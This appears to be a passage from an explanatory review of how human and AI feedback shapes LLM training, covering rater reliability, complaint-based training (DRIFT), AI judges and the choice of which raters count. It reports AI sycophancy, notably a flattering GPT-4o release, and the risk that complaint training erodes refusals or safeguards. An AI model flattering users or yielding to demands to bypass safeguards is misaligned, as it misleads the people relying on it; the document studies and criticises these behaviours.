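*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates people's reliability and the correct preference together, using cases where several people judged the same pair. Without an outside check, a large group that makes the same mistake can look more reliable than a small group that notices it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters who make the same choice when they are asked again later, when the question is reworded or when the order of the answers is swapped. This doesn't compare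 raters with each other, so it wouldn't penalise careful people for being outnumbered. But a rater who always chooses the flattering answer is also consistent, so the developer would still need something like planted errors to detect credulity.

### Learning from complaints

Users often complain in the conversation without clicking a feedback button. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the complaints that GPT-4 had found in the WildFeedback conversations. For each complaint, the reply that had annoyed the user served as the bad example. The model being trained read the complaint and wrote a new reply, which served as the good example. After training on these pairs, the model wrote new replies to the same complaints, and the process repeated.

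After two rounds, scores on WildBench, a test based on difficult requests from real users, had risen from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter version. Both models' win rates on another test, AlpacaEval 2, rose by about nine percentage points. A rival method that learned from the replies users had liked made both models worse.

The comparison seems to favour critics over satisfied users, but the methods also differed in where their good examples came from. The rival method reused the same ones, whereas *DRIFT* generated new ones each round. *DRIFT* also improved the models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than users had scored the answers, so some of the benefit probably came from the training method itself.

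Learning from complaints could also teach a model to do whatever angry users demand. If someone complains about a refusal to give dangerous instructions, the refusal is treated as a bad example. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found no increase in toxic replies or in successful attempts to get around the models' safeguards. They didn't test whether the models gave in to users who were wrong. The method also learns only from people who complain (Hirschman's "voice") and misses those who leave without complaining ("exit").

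### Can AI judges replace people?

A developer can also write down principles for how an assistant should behave and have another AI model check its answers against them. An AI judge doesn't get annoyed and leave, and it can check thousands of answers a day. But written principles don't help unless somebody measures whether the assistant follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

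According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI later built such a measure into training by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. In early tests with real users, GPT-5's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users. A developer can therefore reduce flattery without waiting for users to object. However, the system card doesn't explain how OpenAI assigned the scores. If OpenAI measured the improvement with similar scoring, it could have overlooked any kind of flattery that the training scores missed.

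OpenAI used an AI model with web access to check for factual errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the model had tended to find more real errors than the people had. A good AI judge may therefore catch mistakes that most users would accept.

It can also miss mistakes that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Models then revised each answer, with and without a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with the explanation and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78% and 43%.

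The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It picked the corrected answer 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash's. Otherwise it picked the answer that was still wrong or called a tie. The uncorrected revisions more often contained changes of style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

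Gemini 3 Flash also judged Qwen's revisions. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it would have needed a user's help. An AI judge is therefore least reliable on the errors that developers most need careful people to catch. Newer models should catch more of these errors, but the assistants they judge are improving too, and the mistakes those assistants still make will be harder to find.

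The judge did worse with complaints from real conversations, choosing the corrected answer in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. These figures are less certain because another AI model decided which answers had solved the user's problem, and its verdicts matched a human's only slightly better than chance would predict. Its verdicts matched much more closely on the planted errors, where it was told exactly what the mistake was. This suggests having careful people point out errors and AI judges check whether a new answer fixes them. In a smaller test, even a user saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of errors that Qwen fixed from 49% to 60%.

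### Who decides which people count?

All these remedies give somebody the power to decide whose judgement matters. A developer could define careful people as those who agree with its staff, or misjudge what people want. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview may know that the assistant is flattering them. In that case, discounting their rating because they didn't object would override their preference rather than correct an error.

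Gordon and colleagues reply that every developer already makes this choice, since a majority vote gives control to the largest group in the data. Stating the shares openly lets other people see the choice and object to it, but it doesn't make the choice fair. In the experiment, moderators decided which groups would sit on the juries, and their community members had no say. Robust training raises the same issue because it puts the worst-off group first, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether that is the right principle of justice.

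It is better to have different people judge accuracy and taste, in line with Coyne's distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority. Some developers have already asked raters narrower questions. In 2022, for example, DeepMind asked whether an answer broke a particular rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice. In the invented example below, people who know the subject look for errors, and a random sample of current and former users say which answers they like.

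| Answer | Experts who find no serious error | Users who like it |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt and accurate | 95% | 50% |
| Friendly and inaccurate | 40% | 75% |
| Friendly and accurate | 95% | 70% |

If the developer trained on users' opinions alone, the inaccurate answer would win. Requiring first that 90% of experts find no serious error would make the friendly and accurate answer win instead. The credulous users would still help decide how the assistant talks to them, but they could no longer outvote the experts on accuracy.

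Somebody still has to choose the experts and set the 90% requirement, and many answers mix fact with taste. For example, calling a business plan "brilliant" is warm, but it also implies that the business will make money. The person who asked can say whether they enjoyed the warmth, but someone who has run a similar business is better placed to judge the forecast.
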